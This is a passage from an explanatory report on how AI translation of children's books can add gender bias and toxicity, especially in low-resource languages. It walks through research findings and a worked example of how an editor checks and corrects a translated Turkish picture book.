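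Bilingual families are often better protected. A mother who reads both Turkish and German can compare the two versions, and a child who knows the school's copy may notice that the fox is no longer a girl. But in many migrant families, no parent reads both languages. Suppose a seven-year-old girl brings home a German picture book, and her father, who has just arrived from Afghanistan, uses his phone to translate it into Dari. He can judge whether the Dari reads well but can't check it against the German, and his daughter is the only one there who can read both. Such families also have a strong reason to use AI, since nearby shops and libraries may stock few books in their language.

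For speakers of low-resource languages, whether anyone checks an AI translation depends on who makes the book. On StoryWeaver, a volunteer who speaks the language well could correct the AI's first draft, although the site is open to anyone. If a charity abroad produced a hundred books at once in a language that none of its staff could read, nobody would check the translations. There is no sign of this in the evidence on StoryWeaver or the commercial services, but cheap translation makes it possible.

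Age has opposite effects on the last two factors. A four-year-old at bedtime has an adult present but little experience to judge a story by. Macquarie University's *Bedtime stories by ChatGPT?*, which is about AI-written books, warns that young readers may struggle to recognise poor information or harmful stereotypes, and says books for toddlers and early readers are especially vulnerable. A ten-year-old reading a translated novel on a Kindle may notice when a character's behaviour makes no sense, but is probably alone.

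Children who belong to a misdescribed group may meet no more changes than their classmates, but each change concerns them personally. They can also be the best at noticing. If a translation has children hunting for eggs at Eid, a Muslim child knows this is wrong, but a classmate from another background may believe it. The classmate is then more exposed, although the Muslim child may have to deal with the mistaken belief in the playground. Changes in tone are harder to notice. A young wheelchair user may feel that "confined to a wheelchair" is wrong without being able to explain why.

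Girls are by far the largest of these groups. In tests with human characters, the masculine default has appeared in every language pair, including pairs of major languages that commercial services already cover. Even so, an individual girl reading in Spanish may be much less exposed than a child whose language a model can barely write.

### When the alternative is no book

Children who have few books in their own language may be the most exposed. A parent in Berlin who rejects a clumsy translation can borrow another book, but parents elsewhere may have nothing else to borrow. Pratham Books cites a UNESCO estimate that 40% of people lack access to education in their own language, and links the shortage of reading material in children's mother tongues to poor reading skills.

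Amna Singh, a senior manager at StoryWeaver, said its books let Gondi speakers in India see their own identity in a storybook for the first time, which she called "a moment of pride". Speakers of Toto, who number about 200, have used the site to store their knowledge and language. StoryWeaver also enabled books in Chocholteco, an Indigenous language of Mexico. Pratham Books describes them as the first written texts in that language in over a decade.

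These are strong arguments for translating children's books into small languages, but weaker ones for using AI to do it, because people appear to have made the books. AI can add to volunteers' work only if its drafts save them time. If drafts score near 3 on average, a fluent speaker might correct one faster than translating from scratch, but at 1.61 it would probably be better to start from scratch.

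Scarcity can also make a bad translation more harmful. If a child has ten books in Gondi, a faulty one makes up a tenth of the child's reading in the language, and the child has few others to compare it with. It could teach the child a word that no Gondi speaker uses.

Children may also have access to stories without a translated book. Their family may have the original in a second language, or a grandmother may tell stories that nobody has written down. StoryWeaver's managers want more local tales on the platform as well as better translations. A local tale in its original language has no translation errors, and recording one may take a volunteer no longer than repairing a poor translation of *The Three Little Pigs*.

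Even so, refusing all AI translation until it is perfect would harm children with few books in their language more than anyone else. For them, a short book that a speaker has corrected is much better than no book, even if a sentence or two is slightly awkward. The case for AI translation is far weaker in languages such as French or German, where it mainly saves publishers money and children already have plenty to read.

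### What wording and stories do to children

A child exposed to a change in translation isn't necessarily harmed by it. No published study seems to have given children AI-translated books and measured what they came to believe. Studies of how children respond to wording and stories make some harm plausible, but they don't show how much an AI translation would cause.

In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Janet Hyde asked American schoolchildren and university students to make up a story from an opening sentence. When the sentence used "he" to mean anyone, 7% of the schoolchildren told a story about a female character, compared with 30% of the university students. Children seem to take a general "he" more literally than adults do. The experiments on adults with French and German masculine forms described earlier may therefore underestimate the effect on children.

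Hyde's finding applies better to masculine plurals than to a translated story's hedgehog, whose "his" refers to one particular animal. For example, a French translation might turn a class of happy "pupils" into "élèves" who are "contents" (happy, in the masculine form). Adults may read the class as mixed while a six-year-old pictures boys.

Wording also affects how children think about jobs. *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?* (Wössner, 2026) summarises studies by Vervecken and colleagues in which job descriptions used either the masculine form alone or both the masculine and feminine forms, such as "Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure" for engineers in German. Children had a more balanced idea of who does the work when the descriptions used both forms. An AI translation that makes nearly every baker, doctor and teacher masculine is closer to the masculine-only descriptions.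 But the findings may not fully apply to picture books, because children in an experiment give a job title their full attention, while a baker in a picture book may appear on only one page, beside a drawing of a woman.

Stories can shift stereotypes too, at least for a short time. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes*, Block and colleagues (2022) gave 336 children aged six to eleven brief stories that linked maths with boys, with girls or with neither. The stories affected how strongly the children linked maths with boys in a test of automatic associations. The researchers designed these stories to convey a message about gender. A mistranslated pronoun is a much weaker cue, though a child may encounter it repeatedly.

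Picture books are a concern partly because stereotypes form during the years when adults read aloud to children most. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) asked children aged five to seven who was "really, really smart". From the age of six, girls were less likely than boys to choose their own sex, and they began to avoid games meant for "really, really smart" children. Wössner cites research in which children as young as two and a half distinguished men's jobs from women's. Neither finding shows that books cause these beliefs, because children could also have learned them from parents, teachers, toys and television.

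Children can acquire a male bias even if their language has no gendered pronouns. Wössner cites a study by Renström and colleagues (2022) that found this bias among speakers of Turkish and Finnish. A Finnish child who hears "opettaja" (teacher) may already picture a man, in which case an English "he" adds less bias than a count of pronouns suggests. But an adult reading the Finnish text aloud can point at the teacher and call her by a grandmother's name. If the English text uses "he", a child who is following the words will object.

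## How a translated book can be checked and corrected

Most of the errors described so far are easy to fix but hard to find, because a translation with a wrong "his" reads as smoothly as a correct one. An editor needs several checks, since each one misses errors that another would catch.

Suppose a small British publisher wants an English edition of an invented Turkish picture book for five-year-olds, *Eşek ve Kapı* ("The Donkey and the Door"). On the morning of Bayram, a Muslim feast, a crow makes fun of a donkey's huge head. Snow then traps the baker inside the bakery by jamming the door, and the donkey pushes it open with its head. The book has 12 pages and about 150 words, and an LLM will write the first draft of the translation.

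### Before translation

The editor first lists the characters with someone who reads Turkish, ideally the author.

| Character | Sex in the words | Sex in the pictures | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granny | Female | Female | "she" |
| Ali | Male, from his name | Male | "he" |
| The baker | Unstated | Female | "she" |
| The donkey | Unstated | No clue | Avoid "he" and "she" |
| The crow | Unstated | No clue | Avoid "he" and "she" |
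| The hedgehog | Unstated | No clue | Avoid "he" and "she" |

The pictures need their own column because they can show facts that the text leaves out. Turkish "fırıncı" can mean a baker of either sex, and only the drawings show that this baker is a woman. The sheet gives the model that fact, but it also passes on any mistakes the editor makes when filling it in. If the editor assumes that the crow is male and writes "he", the translation will also use "he".

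The next step is a word list that sets how certain words are translated. "Eşek" becomes "donkey", never "ass", and Bayram keeps its name. "Pofuldak", a bun the author made up, becomes "pufflebun". The list should also cover words inside the drawings, such as the "KAPALI" ("closed") sign on the bakery door, because software may skip them. Amazon says Kindle Translate can't translate text embedded in images.

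The crow's taunt, "Hey, koca kafalı eşek!" (literally "Hey, huge-headed donkey!"), needs its own instruction. The editor asks for a mild playground insult that still mentions the head, because the ending depends on that detail. "Big-headed" would be wrong because it means conceited in English. Notes like this prevent a translation from being milder or harsher than the original, but only in passages that somebody recognised as risky.

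### During translation

The editor gives the model the whole text, the pictures, the character sheet and the word list together, so that a fact on page 12 can affect the translation of page 1. The editor also asks it to mark each place where the Turkish allows several readings and to offer two or three wordings. For "Çok acıkmıştı" ("was very hungry"), it might offer "The donkey was very hungry" and "What a hungry donkey!" If the model misses an ambiguity and writes "his head" without marking the place, the editor gets no warning.

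The most detailed test of such instructions used a novel for adults. In July 2025, Yim, in *Preserving Ambiguity*, had three GPT models translate 183 sentences from Kim Hye-jin's Korean novel *Concerning My Daughter*. The narrator, who struggles to accept her daughter's partner, always calls the partner "geu ae" ("that person" or "that child"), which doesn't reveal a gender. Each model translated the sentences one at a time with three prompts:

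1. The plain prompt only asked for a translation.
2. The context prompt added that "geu ae" refers to Lane, a woman.
3. The ambiguity prompt kept that information, cast the model as a literary translator sensitive to gender identity, and told it to preserve ambiguity "where appropriate".

Yim then counted the words that the translations used for the partner, classifying words such as "she", "girl" and "he" as gendered and words such as "Lane", "they" and "the child" as ungendered. The table gives the gendered share, calculated from these counts.

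| Model | Plain prompt | Context prompt | Ambiguity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 79% | 58% |

In Jamie Chang's published translation, the gendered share was 50%. With the ambiguity prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came fairly close to that figure, but GPT-3.5 did not. Yim concludes that instructions about ambiguity work better on the newer models. GPT-4o's results support this, since its gendered share fell by 21 points from the context prompt to the ambiguity prompt. But GPT-4's share fell by only 2 points, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

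The plain prompt produced the most neutral translations, because the models often wrote "the child" or "the kid". But it also produced the highest number of masculine words, with 15 from GPT-3.5, 32 from GPT-4 and 10 from GPT-4o. When the prompt said that Lane was a woman, no model used more than two masculine words, and with the ambiguity prompt none used any. Telling a model that the baker is a woman should therefore work well.

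The evidence is weaker for the donkey. The ambiguity prompt asked for ambiguity but also stated Lane's gender, and none of the prompts told the model that a character's sex was unknown and should stay that way. A neutral noun doesn't guarantee a neutral pronoun either. Given the plain prompt, GPT-4 wrote "The child calmly states his name", where GPT-4o wrote "their name". Yim ran each prompt only once, on models that are now old, so although the instruction is worth including, an editor should still check the result.

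### Wordings that leave the sex open

Human translators have developed ways to avoid unnecessary "he"s. Mossberg (2021), in *Finns det kvinnliga astronauter?* ("Are There Any Female Astronauts?"), compared three French non-fiction books for children with their Swedish translations. The translator of one, a question-and-answer book for ages four to seven, used several techniques:

| Technique | French original, in English | Swedish translation, in English |
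|---|---|---|
| Name the group | The surgeon (masculine) and his team | The operating staff |
| Use a second noun instead of a pronoun | The painter … he | The painter … the artist |
| Describe the situation | The patient (masculine) | The person having the operation |
| Use the plural | The doctor … he | The doctors |

The plural wouldn't suit a story about one donkey, but using a second noun or rewriting the sentence would avoid "his". For example, "The donkey pushed the door with his head" can become "The donkey lowered that huge head and pushed", which also reminds listeners of the crow's taunt.

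The other two translators used such techniques less often, and all three sometimes made the text more masculine than it had to be. For French words meaning "scientists" or "researchers", they sometimes wrote "vetenskapsmän", literally "men of science", although Swedish has the neutral "forskare". In the French text of a book about space, men and women from all over the world can apply to be astronauts, and only the best go up. The Swedish version keeps "both men and women", but only the very best become "besättningsmän" ("crewmen"). Human translations therefore need the same checks as AI translations.

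A translator can't correct bias in a book's pictures by changing the words. In the question-and-answer book, Mossberg counted 300 pictures of people whose sex was recognisable. Of these, 204 showed only boys or men, and 26 showed only girls or women. A foreign publisher usually buys the pictures and layout as a finished package, so the translator has to work around them.

### Counting the characters

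Even with good instructions, the first draft may contain errors. Suppose it includes these lines:

| Page | Turkish, word for word | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crow flapped wings: "Hey, huge-headed donkey!" | The crow flapped his wings. "Hey, stupid donkey!" |
| 5 | Baker took pofuldaks out of oven | The baker took her puddings out of the oven. |
| 9 | Donkey pushed door with head | The donkey pushed the door with his head. |
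| 12 | Granny put donkey to sleep | Granny put the donkey to sleep. |

The editor goes through the character sheet and records each character's gender in the English draft. The Turkish book, including its pictures, has two female characters, one male and three unmarked. The draft has two female, three male and one unmarked, because the model wrote "his wings" and "his head". The male share rises from 17% to 50%, an amplification of 33 percentage points, while the female share stays at 33%.

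The comparison has to be made character by character, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If the draft had made Ali a girl and the baker a man, the totals for those two would be the same. Counting also can't detect changes in what characters do or how the text describes them. For example, a translation could get every pronoun right and still make the baker fussy and Ali brave.

A person can match pronouns to six characters in a few minutes. A publisher with hundreds of books could use software instead, but would have to check samples by hand because such software also makes mistakes.

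### Automatic flags, then and now

A text search for "pufflebun" shows that the agreed word is missing from page 5, where the translation has "puddings" instead. Finding the added "stupid" on page 3 requires a tool that looks for insults. In 2023, researchers built two filters meant to remove added toxicity during translation, both for translation-only systems.

*ReSeTOX* intervenes in the middle of a sentence. A detector checks the unfinished translation, and if it finds a toxic word, the method slightly adjusts the model's attention, changing how much each earlier word influences the next one. The model then scores the possible next words again. The adjustment tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

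**loss = α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × faithfulness loss**

The toxicity loss falls when the model shifts probability to harmless words, and the faithfulness loss falls when the new probabilities stay close to the original ones. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight each loss gets.

The method cut added toxicity by 57% on average across 164 languages. The researchers report that it preserved 99.5% of translation quality, but they measured this on ordinary sentences with almost no toxicity to remove. In the six languages they examined most closely, similarity in meaning fell to about 95% of its earlier level on the sentences that had triggered toxicity.

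In three examples, correction removed the toxic word, but it restored the original meaning in only one. The system had used a swear word in French to describe a "stinky guy", and the correction replaced it with "puant", which is correct. In Spanish, "dreadlocked grandfathers" had become grandfathers with "tetas" (a vulgar word for breasts), and the correction changed them to "daring" grandfathers. In Catalan, the system had translated "shaggy veteran" with an insult, and the corrected version says only that he is a veteran.

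Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, presented a simpler filter called MinTox:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. A program searches the translation for words on a toxicity list, and accepts the translation if it finds none.
3. If it finds one, it searches the source text too. If the source also contains a listed word, the translation stays as it is.
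4. If the source is clean, the program bans the toxic words it found, and the system translates the sentence again.

MinTox removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity. It removed the smallest share from spoken output, where later stages of the system could bring toxic words back. In a comparison on descriptions of people, the same translation system produced flagged words in 0.41% of translations without a filter, 0.23% with ReSeTOX and 0.03% with MinTox.

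Banning words sometimes restored the meaning as well. In Spanish, "stocky girl" had been translated as "stupid girl", and after the ban the translation used "robusta", which is right. But in Catalan, the insult "porqueria" (roughly "filth") came back 17 times, because the program had banned only one way of splitting the word into tokens.

MinTox could fail on page 3 in two ways. "Eşek" is also a common Turkish insult, so if it were on the Turkish list, MinTox would leave "stupid donkey" unchanged. If it weren't, MinTox would ban "stupid", and the system might write "silly donkey", which is milder but still leaves out the huge head.

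In newer work on LLMs, Dan and colleagues describe other methods, including using LLMs as detectors, having a model rewrite its own toxic output, and filtering the request and the answer separately. They recommend combining methods because none handles every failure. They also warn that such methods tend to work worse in languages with little training text and can make the writing more generic, formal or English-like. These conclusions concern LLM output in general, and translations of children's books may bring further problems.

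An editor using ChatGPT can do a version of the checking and rewriting by hand, but can't adjust the model's attention. The editor can give a second model each Turkish sentence with its English translation and ask it to list any insult, frightening detail or gender that appears in only one of them. This could catch "his" as well as "stupid". However, the second model may have the same biases as the first and fail to flag "his".

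For a longer book, LLMs can also check consistency. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-LitEval*, used three LLM-based checkers, one each for key terms, narrative voice and style, and combined their scores:

**overall score = 0.3 × terms + 0.3 × voice + 0.4 × style**

Kim and colleagues tested it on English translations of a Korean edition of *The Little Prince*, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.890 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.710. They didn't compare these scores with human judgements, so the scores may not match a good editor's assessment. A checker for terms might detect that "pufflebun" became "pudding" halfway through a novel, but, like Amazon's consistency check, it could miss that a donkey is always called "he".

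### What a toxicity score misses for a five-year-old

A general toxicity score reflects how offensive a remark is likely to seem, usually in an online conversation. "The man waited under the bed with a knife" contains no insult, so it may score low even though few parents would read it to a five-year-old at bedtime.

In *PG-STORY*, Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2024) proposed five labels for content that may be unsuitable for children under ten. They trained a classifier to apply these labels and compared it with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. The table shows how much of the unsafe text each tool caught.

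| Label | Perspective API | Child-specific classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity and slurs | 68% | 92% |
| Sex and nudity | 68% | 87% |
| Violence and scariness | 24% | 82% |
| Alcohol, drugs and tobacco | 32% | 50% |
| Discrimination and bias | 61% | 93% |

The general score missed about three-quarters of the violent or frightening text. But the comparison favours the child-specific classifier, because it was trained on part of the same collection. The text came from Reddit, Twitter, Wikipedia and YouTube, and about nine in ten examples of violence were labelled violent only because they contained a word on a list. The classifier's advantage could be much smaller on picture books.

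The researchers also had people label 1,000 short stories and excerpts twice, first as whole passages and then sentence by sentence. Labeling whole passages matters because sentences that are harmless on their own can be frightening together, such as "The lights went out," "The stairs creaked" and "Nobody else was home."

These labels have limits for a book like the one about the donkey. They treat everyone under ten alike, although a nine-year-old may enjoy a story that frightens a five-year-old. The people who applied them came from the United States, Britain and Australia, so their idea of what is too frightening may differ from a Turkish parent's. The approach also favours caution. When the researchers gave ChatGPT 85 requests for children's stories, their classifier flagged 52% of the results as inappropriate. It isn't clear how much of that is due to inappropriate stories and how much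 is due to a strict classifier.

A label for unsuitable content also doesn't show whether the translation added that content. If a Turkish story is frightening, a faithful English version will be too, and the publisher should have considered that before buying the rights. To find what the translation added, the editor has to label both versions and compare the labels.

### The reader who knows both languages and the age group

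None of these checks is likely to find the problem on page 12. "Granny put the donkey to sleep" matches the Turkish word for word, has the right genders and contains no insult. But English speakers often use "put to sleep" to mean "euthanize" when talking about animals. The drawing shows Granny singing, so a reader who speaks Turkish and English and often reads to five-year-olds would probably notice the clash and suggest "Granny sang the donkey to sleep."

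The same person can judge whether the taunt is as strong in English as in Turkish, and whether children will laugh at "pufflebun". Reading the book aloud with the pictures helps, because that is how a five-year-old will experience it. But this reader may well miss "his head", since a male donkey sounds normal to most people. The editor should therefore count the male and female characters as a separate check, however good the reader is.

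If no one person has all these skills, two people can share the job. A Turkish speaker compares the texts, and a nursery teacher reads the English aloud. They need to talk to each other, or the teacher may tone down the crow's taunt without knowing that the ending depends on it.

A publisher without a Turkish speaker might have a machine translate the English back into Turkish and compare the two Turkish versions. This could reveal the puddings and the missing head, but it would hide the gender errors, because "his head", "her head" and "its head" are all "kafası" in Turkish.

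### What correction can cost

Avoiding pronouns can make a text awkward. If "the donkey" appears five times on a page, a parent will stumble over it, and rewriting every sentence to avoid the repetition may spoil the rhythm. In Yim's test, the instruction to preserve ambiguity lowered six of nine automatic scores for similarity to the human translation, although most of the drops were small and these scores are a poor measure of literary quality. An editor may decide that one "it" for the crow does less harm than a clumsy page, though people disagree about calling a talking animal "it".

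A correction can also remove too much. Tsai and colleagues built a story-writing system that replaced its own unsafe sentences. "Blackwell leaves the building and destroys the shuttle" became "Blackwell leaves the building to relax", and a *T. rex* running from a construction robot ended up running from a project deadline. The new sentences were safe, but the story no longer made sense. Even at best, human judges considered just over half of the rewritten passages safe.

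Editors can also lose the author's meaning for good reasons. In the French text of Mossberg's question-and-answer book, parents seldom give a toy car to a daughter or a toy tea set to a son. In the Swedish text, this is how things used to be, and girls now play football and boys pretend to cook. The picture beside it still shows a boy with a football and a girl with a doll. Mossberg defends such changes in non-fiction, where the translator's main task is to inform children about the world in a way that suits their own time and culture. That defence doesn't apply to changes in fiction such as making the donkey female to balance the cast of a story.

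The bilingual reader's time is the main limit on checking. A 12-page picture book takes perhaps an hour to read, so a publisher has little excuse for skipping it. For a novel of 3,000 sentences, a publisher might ask the reader to check only the flagged passages and a random sample. But even if 60 randomly chosen sentences contain no errors, up to about 5% of the novel's sentences, or 150, could still have them. The reader should also check all dialogue, first appearances of characters, invented words and customs.

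Authors can preview a translation made with Amazon's Kindle Translate but can't edit its text directly, according to Amazon's *Beta* page. An author who learns about a wrong "he" can withdraw the translation, or change the original and have the software translate it again, but the new translation may use the same pronoun. An Amazon spokesperson told the trade publication Slator, for its *Kindle Translate* article, that AI carries out the company's automatic quality check and that language specialists helped develop it.

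### Telling readers that AI was used

Families can decide how closely to check a book only if they know how the publisher made it. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* reports that since 6 September 2023, Amazon has asked everyone who uses its self-publishing service whether a new or revised book contains AI-generated content. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* apply this rule to translations.

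Under this definition, a translation made by an AI tool counts as AI-generated even after substantial editing, so the donkey book would count however carefully the editor corrected it. If a person translates the book and uses AI only to find errors, the work is "AI-assisted" and needs no declaration. The Seattle librarian who translates by hand and checks the grammar with Google Translate would fall into this group.

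However, the rule requires publishers to tell Amazon, not parents. Books made with Kindle Translate do carry a label in the Amazon store. For other translations, the guidelines require a credit for the translator and the original author but don't specify whom to name when an AI did the work.

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* from the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) calls for a clear notice on the finished product if a publisher intends to use generative AI at any point in the process. The notice would be on the book itself, where a parent in a library could see it, and would be needed even if the publisher used AI only for checking.

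The associations also object to AI translation itself. In a joint letter about Kindle Translate, CEATL and the European Writers' Council (CEATL and EWC, 2025) argue that AI flattens texts, cannot grasp humour or metaphor and reportedly reinforces stereotypes. They ask the book trade and readers to support human translators. PEN America's *Concern over reported artificial intelligence use to translate books* responds to reports that the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning would use AI to translate some of its titles into English. The publisher had limited the trial to commercial fiction, but PEN America said this distinction shows how little the industry values translation.

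These groups have a professional interest in the outcome, and the letter's claim about stereotypes relies on unnamed reports. Evidence from other texts supports the claim about gender, although human translators also make too many characters male. The groups' demand for a notice doesn't depend on that claim. For the donkey book, two lines on the copyright page would be enough, stating that an AI system made the first draft from the Turkish and that a named person compared every page with the original. A parent who found a mistake would then know whom to write to.
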